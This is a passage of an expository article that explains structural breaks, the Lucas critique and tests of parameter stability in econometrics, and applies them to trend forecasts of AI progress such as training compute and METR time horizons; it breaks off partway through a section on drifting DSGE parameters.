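# Structural breaks and the Lucas critique as lessons for forecasting AI progress

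## What a trend forecast assumes

Structural breaks and the Lucas critique are ideas from econometrics, which fits statistical models to economic data. A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters of the process that generates the data. That process includes the people and machines whose actions affect the data. The Lucas critique is Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that estimated relations change when policy changes, because people's behaviour depends on the policy. Both ideas help explain how a forecast can fit years of data and then fail. They matter for AI because many forecasts of its progress extend past trends, and AI systems have begun to do some of the research that produced those trends.

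### Fitting a line and extending it

The usual trend forecast in technology is log-linear. If a quantity grows by roughly the same percentage every year, its logarithm plotted over time is close to a straight line. The forecaster fits a line to the logarithms of past values, reads the slope as a growth rate, and extends the line. With logarithms to base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per year. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

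Real data scatter around the line, and it matters how. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare two versions. In the regression version,

yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

where yₜ is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, μ is the slope and eₜ is that year's noise. An unusual year leaves no trace here, since next year's value scatters around the same line as before. The other version is a random walk with drift:

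yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Now each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so every shock nₜ stays in the level for good. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short range. It also yields a formula for how wrong a forecast should be. If the forecaster estimates μ from m past yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead, in units of the estimated noise variance, is

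(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the second bracket comes from shocks that accumulate over time. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope, and it grows with the square of the horizon because a slope error adds the same amount to the forecast error every year.

### What the error band covers

Forecasters often surround the extended line with a band that should contain the outcome, say, 95% of the time. The band given by the formula above accounts for noise and for error in estimating μ, but not for changes in μ itself.

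Standard time-series forecast bands generally allow only for random error. *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, lists three other sources of uncertainty: the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the historical data-generating process will continue. Hyndman had tested the bands from one family of exponential smoothing models, which give recent observations the most weight. Bands with a nominal 95% coverage contained between 71% and 87% of the outcomes. He attributes the shortfall to all the missing sources together, so the effect of breaks alone can't be read from these figures.

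Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, gives a similar list and points out that the underlying model may change slowly or suddenly, as it did for many economic series after the 1973 oil crisis. He also retells an exercise in which ten econometric models used data up to 1980 to forecast the 1990 oil price. Their forecasts often differed a great deal, and none of the ten prediction bands contained the actual price. Wider bands are the obvious remedy, though Chatfield concedes that a realistic 95% band may be too wide to be of much practical use.

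Extrapolation can still be useful. Farmer and Lafond tested their method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then and comparing the forecast with what followed. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, mostly using five past yearly changes as the input and looking up to 20 years ahead. Once they allowed for correlation between successive shocks, the theoretical errors fitted the observed ones well. Their data contain several clear structural breaks, which they did not model, and they conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to override the ability to forecast.

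This is good evidence for straight-line extrapolation, and anyone who expects a break in AI progress should address it. But the hindcasts test only the kinds of breaks that occurred in the sample, which consists largely of industrial chemicals, with some energy technologies, computer hardware and consumer goods. Technologies such as solar panels don't do the research that improves them. Computer chips come closest, since engineers use computers to design them, but the engineers still directed the work. The hindcasts therefore provide little evidence about how large a break would be if a technology took over the work of improving itself.

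### What counts as a break

Econometricians write a break into the equation itself. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, start from a regression whose coefficients stay constant within a regime and change at the break dates between regimes. One break gives two regimes, two breaks give three. Applied to a log-linear trend, this reads

yₜ = aⱼ + bⱼt + uₜ

where j numbers the regimes, a is the level, b is the slope and u is the noise. The level, the slope or both may change at a break date.

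If one year's figure is far off the line and the next is back on it, the first is an outlier rather than a break, and neither a nor b has changed. Chatfield notes, however, that an outlier close to the start of the forecast has a disproportionate effect on both the forecast and its band.

When the level jumps, a changes but b stays the same. The old forecast is wrong by a constant factor from then on, so a quantity that jumps to twice its trend stays at twice its trend. The jump counts as a structural break under the regression version of the noise. Under the random walk, every shock is a permanent jump in level, so a large jump may be only an unusually large draw from an unchanged process.

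A change of slope is a break under either version, and it is the kind that matters most for AI forecasts. After such a break, the old forecast's error starts small and grows without limit.

A smoothly curving trend can look like a structural break when straight lines are fitted to it. If the logarithm of a quantity equals ct², with c constant, a line fitted to the logarithm over years 0 to 5 has a slope of 5c, and one fitted over years 5 to 10 has a slope of 15c. The slope ratio (the slope after a candidate break divided by the slope before) is three, even though no parameter changed. Farmer and Lafond mention studies of computers over long spans that find faster-than-exponential improvement, so Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that real accelerations in AI might be more continuous than a model with a single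 breakpoint allows. Unmodelled curvature is as damaging to a forecast as a break, but anyone asking whether AI research entered a new regime on a particular date needs to tell the two apart.

### A doubling time that halves

Suppose a quantity has doubled every year for ten years and now stands at 100. It now starts to double every six months, but nobody notices, so the forecaster extends the old trend. If yearly noise has a standard deviation of a quarter of a doubling, applying Farmer and Lafond's random-walk formula to the ten past changes gives the forecast's uncertainty band.

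| Years after the break | Forecast | 95% band | Actual value | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 130–300 | 400 | 2 |
| 2 | 400 | 220–730 | 1,600 | 4 |
| 3 | 800 | 370–1,730 | 6,400 | 8 |

The actual values leave out noise after the break. The forecast is one doubling short after a year, two after two years and three after three. The band widens far too slowly to keep the actual values inside it, because its width reflects how far an unchanged process might wander. For roughly the first four months, the actual values are still inside the band, and nothing on the chart would look wrong.

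Refitting the trend only partly solves the problem. After a year, the forecaster can restart from the true value of 400, which removes the accumulated error. But the average of the last ten yearly changes is only 1.1 doublings a year, because nine of them come from the old regime. The forecast for the following year is therefore about 860, while the actual value will be 1,600.

### The series that people extrapolate in AI

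Four measures come up again and again in forecasts of AI progress.

- **Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model.
- **Algorithmic efficiency** tracks how much less training compute a given level of capability needs as methods improve.
- **The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** is Epoch AI's single score per model, combined from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.
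- **Time horizon**, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a given success rate, often 50%.

The ECI is inferred from benchmark scores rather than observed directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each model is given a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, chosen so that the S-shaped function σ(α(C − D)) fits the recorded scores as closely as possible. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, since shifting or stretching the whole scale fits the data equally well. Saying that one model's ECI is twice another's is therefore meaningless, but the ratio of two slopes is meaningful because it stays the same when the scale is shifted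 or stretched.

Forecasters take logarithms of compute, efficiency and time horizon before fitting a straight line, but they extrapolate the ECI without taking its logarithm. The two practices are compatible, since Ho and colleagues found that their capability score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

The four series also depend on one another. In the equation that Ho and colleagues use to estimate algorithmic progress, capability is C = k log F + b, where F is training compute, b is the quality of the algorithms, and k is how much capability rises for each unit increase in log F. A break in one series therefore may not appear in another. If b began to rise faster just as growth in F slowed, C could continue on its previous trend.

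In the same work, Ho and colleagues made a trend forecast by extending the line through the most capable models to October 2028. They converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive because it "doesn't account for the drivers of the trend". They write that growth in compute might slow, or that AI systems might contribute to AI research and speed up algorithmic progress.

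### Three questions in one

Past trends in these series came mainly from the work of human researchers with growing budgets. If AI systems take over that work, the past rate of progress may no longer be a good guide to the future rate.

Forecasters differ widely on how likely AI progress is to accelerate sharply. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that progress in the next few years would triple in pace, fitting the advances of 2018–2024 into two years. The median among superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting skills, was 8%. Estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects, a figure that must refer to the superforecasters, since the experts' median was already higher. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting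 and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND drafted mostly by language models under human direction, treats the degree to which AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to discontinuities. It suggests that planners who assume long timelines should reconsider if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research.

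Arguments on this subject often run three separate questions together.

Statistical tests on existing data can address whether a break has happened, but finding one doesn't establish its cause. Ho and colleagues calculate that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They think the likely reason is the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models were an advance in algorithms, which is not evidence of AI-driven acceleration, meaning faster AI progress caused by AI doing AI research.

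Past values of a series cannot by themselves show whether a break will happen. In the worked example, the ten years before the change look the same whether or not the doubling time is about to halve. So if the reason to expect a break is that something new will enter the process, a straight line up to today is weak evidence against a break next year. The forecaster needs information from outside the series about who or what does the research and what limits it.

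A trend line is a reduced-form relation, a statistical regularity used without modelling its cause. The alternative is to model how researchers and compute produce progress, using structural parameters, which describe the mechanism and are meant to stay fixed when circumstances change. Economists call a parameter invariant if it stays fixed under a stated class of changes, but putting a parameter in an equation does not make it invariant. Ho and colleagues estimated k, which relates compute to capability, on three generations of Meta's LLaMA models and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. These small differences imply that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 5, 4 or 20 a year, respectively. Ho and colleagues add that algorithmic progress could itself change k, in which case a forecast that holds k fixed would fail for the same reason as one that holds the slope fixed.

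## The Lucas critique, step by step

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticized how economists used the large econometric models of the time, which combined many equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices. He accepted their use for forecasting the next few quarters but rejected their use for simulating policies that no government had yet tried.

A dispute about inflation prompted the paper. In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. In simulations, most of the major models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued in the late 1960s that it could not, because people would come to expect the higher inflation and act accordingly.

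### Parameters that depend on policy

In Lucas's notation, the standard model is

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy (output, employment, prices), x stands for policy variables and other outside influences, and ε is a random shock. The parameters θ include such things as the share of extra income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, the economist estimates θ from past data, inserts a new path for x and calculates what happens to y. This only works if θ stays the same whatever path x takes.

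Lucas asked where θ comes from. Households and firms decide what to buy and produce partly on the basis of the income, taxes and prices they expect, so θ already has their forecasts built into it. A sensible forecast of a series depends on how that series behaves, and policy helps determine how it behaves. Lucas therefore wrote policy as a rule with parameters of its own, λ, and let θ depend on them:

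xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

Here η is the unpredictable part of policy. One element of λ might be the central bank's inflation target, and another might be how strongly the bank reacts to unemployment. A change in λ affects the economy by changing both x and θ, but the standard simulation includes only the change in x. It keeps the value of θ that was right for the old regime. The economist needs the whole function θ(λ), and data from a single regime cover only one point of it.

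The critique applies even if people aren't all-knowing. Lucas claimed only that outsiders can predict people's responses when both agree on what the current policy is. If a government changes course through a series of unexplained decisions, people learn about the change gradually, and θ moves in ways that no econometrician can forecast. If the government instead announces a new rule and people understand it, econometricians have some hope of working out the new θ in advance.

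### Consumption and investment

The first of Lucas's three examples is household spending. In Friedman's theory, people spend a fixed share of their permanent income, which is the steady income that would be worth as much as the income they expect. They can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from a weighted average of past incomes. If most past changes in income were temporary, they give the latest year less weight. An econometrician who regresses spending on current and past income will get coefficients that reflect these weights, and the regression will fit well.

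Suppose the government now announces a permanent payment of 100 a year, and everyone believes it. If people spend 90% of permanent income, their spending rises by 90 at once. But the regression treats the payment like any other rise in income, some of which usually proved temporary. With a discount factor of 0.95, and with each year's income given 0.6 times the weight of the year after it, Lucas's formula forecasts a rise of only about 39 in the first year and 59 in the second. The forecast eventually approaches 90. If the payment grows exponentially instead, Lucas showed that the ratio of forecast to actual effect generally doesn't converge to one.

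His second example is the investment tax credit, which refunds part of what a firm pays for new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such policies with a method that implicitly treated every tax change as permanent. But a credit meant to fight recessions is temporary by design, which makes it more powerful. A firm gains by buying equipment while the credit lasts, because the same equipment will cost full price once the credit ends. A permanent credit offers no such gain, because equipment will be just as cheap next year.

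Lucas calculated the difference for a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one, using a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation. Switching the credit on raises the capital firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the Hall–Jorgenson method implies. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and conceded that a more realistic lag would probably reduce the figure somewhat.

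### The Phillips curve with numbers

The third example is the Phillips curve itself. A simple version is

πₜ = πₜᵉ − uₜ

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and u is the unemployment gap, the difference between actual unemployment and its normal level. The slope on the gap is 1, so each point of unexpected inflation goes with one point less unemployment.

Suppose that inflation has averaged zero, and that policy has let 30% of any year's inflation carry over into the next. The best forecast of this year's inflation is then 0.3 times last year's. If that is what people expect, the equation becomes

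πₜ = 0.3πₜ₋₁ − uₜ

An economist who regresses inflation on last year's inflation and the unemployment gap will find coefficients of 0.3 and −1. The fit could stay good for decades. Suppose a government then asks what would happen if it held inflation at 4% permanently. Substituting 4 for both inflation terms gives 4 = 1.2 − u, where u is the unemployment gap, so u = −2.8. Permanent inflation of 4% seems to lower unemployment by 2.8 points.

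That answer requires people to keep expecting 1.2% inflation while they live with 4% year after year. Once they expect 4%, the original equation becomes 4 = 4 − u, so the gap u is zero and the government has 4% inflation with no reduction in unemployment.

Which of the estimated coefficients has moved depends on how the government runs its new policy.

| Policy | Expected inflation | Intercept | Coefficient on last year's inflation | Coefficient on the gap | Gap at steady 4% inflation |
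|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: inflation drifts back towards zero | 0.3πₜ₋₁ | 0 | 0.3 | −1 | −2.8 (the mistaken forecast) |
| New: inflation drifts back towards 4%, equally fast | 2.8 + 0.3πₜ₋₁ | 2.8 | 0.3 | −1 | 0 |
| New: inflation tends to stay wherever it is | πₜ₋₁ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If the government changes only the level that inflation returns to, the intercept changes. If it lets inflation persist, the coefficient on last year's inflation changes. The intercept and this coefficient are both part of people's forecasting rule. The coefficient on the gap, which describes how unemployment and unexpected inflation are related, stays at −1 in both cases.

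Even that coefficient stays the same only under some policies. In Lucas's own model, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level, so they can't tell whether a higher price reflects stronger demand for it or just inflation. They raise output by an amount that depends on which is more likely. If the general price level is as variable as relative prices, they attribute half of any unexpected price change to their own market. If the variance of the general price level then triples, they attribute only a quarter, and the response of output halves. A government that made inflation more erratic would therefore change the slope as well.

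The timing of the failure also depends on what people know. If inflation jumps from zero to 4% without warning, people expect no inflation in the first year and unemployment falls by 4 points, as the regression predicts. If they keep the same forecasting rule in the second year, the regression is still right, and the gap is −2.8. It starts to fail as they change the rule. Lucas saw the same sequence in his own time, when the estimated curves roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation but missed the adverse shift that followed. If the government had announced the 4% inflation and people had believed it, the regression would have failed in the first year.

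### What the 1970s showed

After the oil shock of October 1973, inflation and unemployment in the United States rose together for several years, a combination economists called stagflation. The Phillips curve seemed to disappear. Lucas and fellow economist Thomas Sargent later called the period an "econometric failure on a grand scale" for the large models. They argued that the models had encouraged inflationary policies and that people's expectations had then shifted, as the critique implies.

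Many macroeconomists, and some historians of the subject, have told the story this way ever since. Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues dispute this account in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*. They separate the methodological point that a model's parameters may depend on policy from the historical claim that a change in policy produced stagflation by changing behaviour. The Keynesian economists who ran the large models mostly accepted the methodological point but rejected the historical claim.

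Their alternative explanation was oil and food prices. Lawrence Klein showed that the Wharton model, one of the large commercial models, produced rising inflation and unemployment together when he fed it a food or fuel price shock. Otto Eckstein simulated seven possible causes in a rival model, including changes in monetary policy, fiscal policy and price controls. Only the energy crisis reproduced both the inflation and the unemployment. Stanley Fischer wrote to Lucas in 1981 that he knew of nobody who had shown empirically that the problem Lucas described caused the bad forecasts. In a reply that Goutsmedt and colleagues found in the archives, Lucas separated the question of whether shifting parameters were a serious flaw in the models from the question of whether they were the main source of the 1970s forecast errors. He also agreed that the models could have failed in many other ways.

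The simulations show that an oil shock was enough to produce stagflation in those models. They can't rule out that expectations shifted too, since the models held their behavioural parameters fixed. Klein and Eckstein were also defending their own work, and Goutsmedt and colleagues wrote partly to restore a neglected side of the argument. One repair that Fischer and Alan Blinder recommended was adding expected inflation to the Phillips curve, as Friedman and Phelps had called for. Even so, the 1970s are weaker evidence for the critique than is usually claimed. The simple Phillips curve did not give policymakers a dependable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but a change in policy was at most one of the reasons.

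### Why the same models could forecast well

Lucas praised the short-term record of the large models and attributed it to forecasters not using them as the textbooks described. These forecasters ignored most data from before 1947 and re-estimated their equations often. When an equation had been off in the same direction for several quarters, they adjusted its intercept by the average error.

These habits make sense if the parameters drift. Lucas drew on work by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, in which the parameters θ follow a random walk. The best forecast then gives recent data the most weight, much as the forecasters did. Forecasts one or two quarters ahead can be accurate because θ hardly has time to move, but the uncertainty grows without limit over the long run. A good short-term record is therefore no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a lasting change in policy.

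Lucas concluded that his argument was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting. It matters there when policy changes suddenly and people understand what the change means. For example, an income tax surcharge that everyone knows to be temporary immediately raises the share of disposable income that households spend, because they don't cut their spending in proportion to a brief loss of income.

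### Frisch, Haavelmo and Marschak

Lucas himself said that the founders of econometrics, particularly Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, had anticipated most of his criticisms. Marschak discussed the problem in a 1953 essay on economic measurement for policy and prediction. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, these early econometricians treated structural change as a practical difficulty that mattered only in some cases.

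The idea goes back at least to a memorandum Ragnar Frisch wrote for a 1938 conference at Cambridge on Tinbergen's statistical work. Trygve Haavelmo took the term *autonomy* from it and explained it with a car in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (1944). A driver who tested a car on a flat, dry road could learn very precisely how its top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. That would be enough to drive at a chosen speed, but the driver would learn nothing about how the car works. The relation could break down as soon as any working part changed, even though the laws of thermodynamics and friction that govern the parts would still hold.

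The relation between pedal and speed has little autonomy, because it depends on many other relations holding at the same time. Haavelmo defined a relation's degree of autonomy by the range of possible structures in which it would still hold. He also showed how low autonomy arises. When three equations jointly determine three variables, we can solve them so that each variable depends only on outside influences. Each solution mixes the parameters of all three equations, so a change in one equation may shift all three solutions, even though the other two equations are still true. He called relations derived by combining others *confluent*, and noted that they can never be more autonomous than the relations they came from.

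A trend line is an extreme case. If the outside influences grow steadily, every variable in the system can be written as a function of time, and the trend line may fit excellently. The trend then depends on all the system's equations and on the steady growth of every outside influence.

Haavelmo distinguished a relation's autonomy, meaning the range of changes it would survive, from its persistence, which depends on which changes occur. A relation with very little autonomy can hold for decades if nothing beneath it changes, so a long record of stability can't show that it is autonomous. He also thought that no statistical procedure could settle whether a relation is autonomous. Every system of equations might follow from a more basic one, and choosing a good starting point, which he called an art, takes factual knowledge of what is likely to change.

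### Sims's reply

Christopher Sims accepted the critique's logic but denied that it had much practical force. In *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models* (1982), he argued that permanent regime changes are by definition rare, and that what looks like one is usually a political shift that the public knows may be reversed. Most government decisions therefore resemble earlier ones, and past data show what followed. He called the critique a "cautionary footnote" to policy analysis of this kind.

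His example was a tax on peanuts. The effect depends on both supply and demand, but if the tax has often changed for reasons unrelated to either, an economist doesn't need to estimate them. A reduced-form regression of price and quantity on the tax rate is enough. If no government had ever taxed peanuts, the economist would have to estimate supply and demand separately and rely on assumptions about both.

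Sims therefore saw the critique as a special case of a familiar warning that a statistical model becomes unreliable far outside the range of the data used to fit it. But he credited Lucas's side with showing that this range depends on more than the size of each change. Suppose the money supply usually changes by about 3% a quarter, up or down at random. A rise of 25% in one quarter is outside past experience. So are twelve rises of 3% in a row, although each would be ordinary alone. In the Phillips curve example, a single year of 4% inflation may be well within the historical range, while ten such years in a row are not.

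Sims also thought that economists would soon notice a failing Phillips curve. If they added more past inflation rates to the equation, they would find that unemployment depends on the gap between current inflation and its recent average. They could then give roughly the right advice without any theory of expectations. This is a fair answer for an adviser who can revise the advice every few months, but it helps less when someone must choose a policy or publish a long-range forecast before the new regime has produced any data.

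Lucas and Sims therefore disagree mostly about how often unprecedented changes happen. Sims allowed that they can happen. If one political camp has been in charge for the whole sample, he accepted, a correct model of expectations could predict the effects of the other camp's policies, while past data alone would be little help. Whether the past contains anything similar also matters when AI systems take over AI research. If it doesn't, Sims's argument gives no reason for confidence in a reduced-form relation.

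### A break with a stated cause

A report of a structural break states that parameters changed, and perhaps when. The Lucas critique also gives a cause, which is a change in policy. The parameters that contain people's expectations should begin to change when people learn of the new policy and believe it. Anyone who knows the new policy rule and understands the decisions people face can work out the direction of the change in advance. In the Phillips curve example, the intercept of 2.8 could have been calculated before the new policy had been in place for a year.

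Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. The Lucas critique covers more cases, since a policy change made for reasons unrelated to the regularity can also shift people's behaviour.

Most breaks may have other causes. Lucas noted that some parameters drift because technology changes, and he thought a random walk probably described that drift well. *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* attributes forecast failure to large, unanticipated shifts in "deterministic factors", which in a regression are terms such as the intercept and the trend. On this view, econometric models sometimes break down for reasons other than the Lucas critique, and may still be useful for policy.

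The two explanations can overlap. When the government in the example starts aiming for 4% inflation, the intercept rises from 0 to 2.8, which is a deterministic shift caused by a change in policy. But a run of oil shocks that added 2.8 points to inflation every year, each of them unforeseen, would produce exactly the same equation:

πₜ = 2.8 + 0.3πₜ₋₁ − uₜ

A test for a break would find the same change on the same date in both cases. With inflation steady at 4%, unemployment would be at its normal level in both. To tell the cases apart, an economist would need evidence from outside the regression, such as surveys of expected inflation, oil prices, or the central bank's announcements.

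## Whether policy-invariant models have held up

Lucas's remedy was to model people's decisions directly. An economist would write down what people want, what they can produce and how they form expectations, then work out how they would behave under any policy. The model's structural parameters, often called deep parameters, describe tastes and technology.

### How a DSGE model is built

The usual model of this kind is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. "Dynamic" means that people's choices today depend on what they expect in the future, "stochastic" means that random shocks hit the economy, and "general equilibrium" means that the economist solves for all markets together. Building one takes five steps.

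1. Households choose how much to spend, save and work so as to maximise their satisfaction over time. A discount factor describes how much less they value spending next quarter than spending now.
2. Firms turn capital and labour into goods and set prices to maximise profit. Many models assume that only a random fraction of firms can choose a new price each quarter, an assumption known as Calvo pricing. The other firms keep their old price or raise it automatically with past inflation, which economists call indexation.
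3. The central bank follows a rule, such as raising interest rates when inflation or output is high.
4. Households and firms know the rule and have rational expectations, meaning that their forecasts match what the model itself implies.
5. The economist adds random shocks, requires supply to equal demand in every market, and solves the whole system.

In the solution, output and inflation depend on their own past values, much as in the older models. But the economist now knows how each coefficient depends on the deep parameters and the policy rule, which is the function θ(λ) that the older models lacked. To study a new policy, the economist changes the rule, keeps the deep parameters and solves the model again.

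Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. In one version of his model, the coefficient linking output to last quarter's interest rate is

−s(1 − m) / (1 − pn + smg)

where s is how strongly output responds to interest rates, p is how much of last quarter's output gap persists, m and n are the weights of expected rather than past interest rates and output, and g is how strongly the central bank reacts to output. Take s = 0.1, p = 0.95, m = 0.5 and n = 0.1, which are among the values he considers. If the central bank doubles its reaction g from 0.5 to 1, the coefficient moves from −0.054 to −0.052. It does depend on policy, as Lucas argued, but the effect is tiny because g enters the formula multiplied by s and m.

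In the same example, the coefficient on past inflation is less steady, changing from 0.05 to −0.03 when the bank reacts much more strongly to inflation. How much the critique matters therefore depends on how far the coefficients shift, and economists have tried to measure this in real data.

### Super exogeneity

In 1983, Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced super exogeneity, the main concept for such tests. A variable x that explains y in an equation is super exogenous if an economist can estimate the equation without modelling the process that generates x, and if the equation's parameters stay the same when that process changes.

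For example, suppose firms set investment equal to the demand they expect next quarter, and 90% of any change in demand carries over from one quarter to the next. A regression of investment on current demand will give a coefficient of 0.9. If the carry-over then falls to 30%, firms that understand the change will invest only 0.3 for each unit of current demand. If the coefficient stays at 0.9 even though the carry-over has fallen, that is evidence that firms do not forecast in this way.

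Engle and Hendry developed formal tests in 1993. One test adds variables that account for the break in x, such as an indicator for the new regime, to the equation for y. The equation passes if these variables explain nothing further. A pass means little unless the process behind x actually broke, since almost any equation looks stable when nothing has changed.

In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and classified the evidence in each. They found virtually no empirical support for the critique. They also used super exogeneity tests on UK money demand to show how data can refute the critique for a particular relation, and reported that many other studies had done the same for other relations.

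This is partly because few economists had looked. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, cite the same survey to show that careful formal tests of the critique's practical importance are hard to find. They also note that since 1976 economists had put most of their effort into building models that should be immune to the critique, and relatively little into checking whether they were.

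### Forward-looking and backward-looking models

Estrella and Fuhrer made that check on three small models of the US economy, using quarterly data from 1966 to 1997. In the backward-looking model, inflation and output depend only on past inflation, output and interest rates. The simple forward-looking model is derived from theories of optimising households and firms, so inflation and output depend on what people expect them to be next quarter. The third model adds shocks that persist from one quarter to the next.

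The policy changes were at the Federal Reserve, which adopted new operating procedures in October 1979, soon after Paul Volcker became chairman, returned to something like the old ones in 1982, and got a new chairman, Alan Greenspan, in 1987. For each model, Estrella and Fuhrer compared a fit in which the inflation and output equations kept the same parameters throughout with one in which those parameters could differ between regimes. The policy rule could change in both fits. They also repeated the test without specifying a break date, instead estimating the most likely one from the data.

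The p-values below give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the parameters had not changed. The last two columns show how well each model, estimated on data up to the third quarter of 1979, predicted one quarter ahead from then until 1997.

| Model | p-value, break in 1979 | p-value, date unknown | Correlation with actual inflation | Correlation with actual output gap |
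|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.019 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Simple forward-looking | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | −0.90 | 0.18 |
| Forward-looking, persistent shocks | 0.0015 | below 0.001 | 0.64 | 0.11 |

The models designed to survive a change of policy were less stable than the backward-looking model, which ignored expectations. The backward-looking model passed the stability tests at every known break date, but failed when the break date was estimated from the data as 1983. A revised version of the study appeared as *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models* (2003).

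Two details weaken the case against the forward-looking models. The simple model failed the test only because its intercepts shifted as average inflation and the average output gap changed. Its other coefficients passed, but the model fitted the data so badly that almost any values might have passed. For the model with persistent shocks, the p-value for the 1979 break rose from 0.0015 to 0.11 when Estrella and Fuhrer used simulations to account for how the test behaves in samples of this size.

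The correlations also serve as a comparison of forecasts, since the backward-looking model is close to a vector autoregression (VAR), a standard statistical model that predicts several series from their recent values. By this measure, the backward-looking model forecast much better. However, correlation ignores constant errors, and the model's predictions of the output gap seem to have been off by a roughly constant amount after 1979.

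These were very simple structural models, and larger ones have done better. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, point to a good forecasting record for DSGE models, even against the judgement of central bank staff. But the larger models also have more features that slow their responses, such as consumption habits, adjustment costs and indexation. Similarly, adding persistent shocks to Estrella and Fuhrer's third model greatly improved its inflation forecasts but also made it more like the backward-looking model. These models' good forecasts may therefore owe more to the added inertia than to their deep parameters.

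### Small shifts or weak tests

Rudebusch used artificial data to investigate why the backward-looking model seemed so stable if the Federal Reserve had changed its behaviour and people look ahead. He built economies in which people had rational expectations, so that the critique was true by construction, and changed the central bank's rule halfway through. He took the rules from published estimates of how the Federal Reserve behaved before and after about 1980, adjusting some to keep the artificial economy stable.

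He then fitted a backward-looking model to each 30-year half of the data, as an unsuspecting economist would, and used a Chow test to check whether separate coefficients for the two halves fit significantly better than one set for both. He used the correct break date and assumed that people recognised the new rule at once, both of which should make a shift easier to find.

Across the different economies and rules, the median rejection rate was 6% and the highest was 16%. A test at the 5% level rejects about 5% of the time even when nothing has changed. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, one combination reached 45%, but most stayed far below that.

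Rudebusch concluded that the critique is correct but had little practical importance for the policy changes he studied. In his simulations, the coefficients moved little, so the low rejection rates were not just due to imprecise estimates. He also noted that similar tests had rejected several models with supposedly deep parameters, including a model of business investment he had studied with two colleagues, so the tests could detect instability when it was large enough. In 1989, John Taylor had reached a conclusion similar to Rudebusch's by simulating an estimated model under fixed and flexible exchange rates.

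In the same results, the test typically finds stability about 94% of the time in an artificial economy where the critique holds, and about 95% of the time in one where people never look ahead. A pass therefore provides almost no information about which kind of economy produced the data. Real samples are also shorter than his 60 years. Estrella and Fuhrer had 32 years of data, in which even the Federal Reserve's change of policy was hard to confirm. When they extended the Fed's pre-1979 rule beyond 1979, the typical error rose from 0.77 to 1.85 percentage points. Yet only one of their two tests found a break in the rule in 1979, and neither found one when the date was treated as unknown.

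Rudebusch also left out intercept shifts, although he acknowledged that a lower inflation target would cause one and called this an obvious effect of the critique. The omission matters because a shift in the intercept alone spoiled the forecast in the earlier Phillips curve example.

Jesper Lindé argued in 2001 that the critique matters in practice and that the usual tests can fail to detect its effects. His evidence also came from artificial data, in which he found significant shifts. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's model reproduced real economic fluctuations poorly, that its policy rules concerned the money supply rather than interest rates, and that the equations he tested were too simple to be of current interest. They disagree largely about which artificial economy is more like the real one, which a stability test cannot determine.

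The two readings are compatible because a small shift is hard to detect. A small effect is reassuring only if policy keeps varying about as much as it has before, and the same condition applies to Sims's defence of reduced-form relations. Rudebusch warned that a model that survived past policy changes might not suit policies outside historical experience, and Estrella and Fuhrer made the same point about shifts that have not yet occurred.

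### Drift in deep parameters

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez instead estimated a DSGE model on 184 quarters of US data, letting its supposedly fixed parameters drift one at a time. The people in the model knew that the parameter could drift and took this into account.

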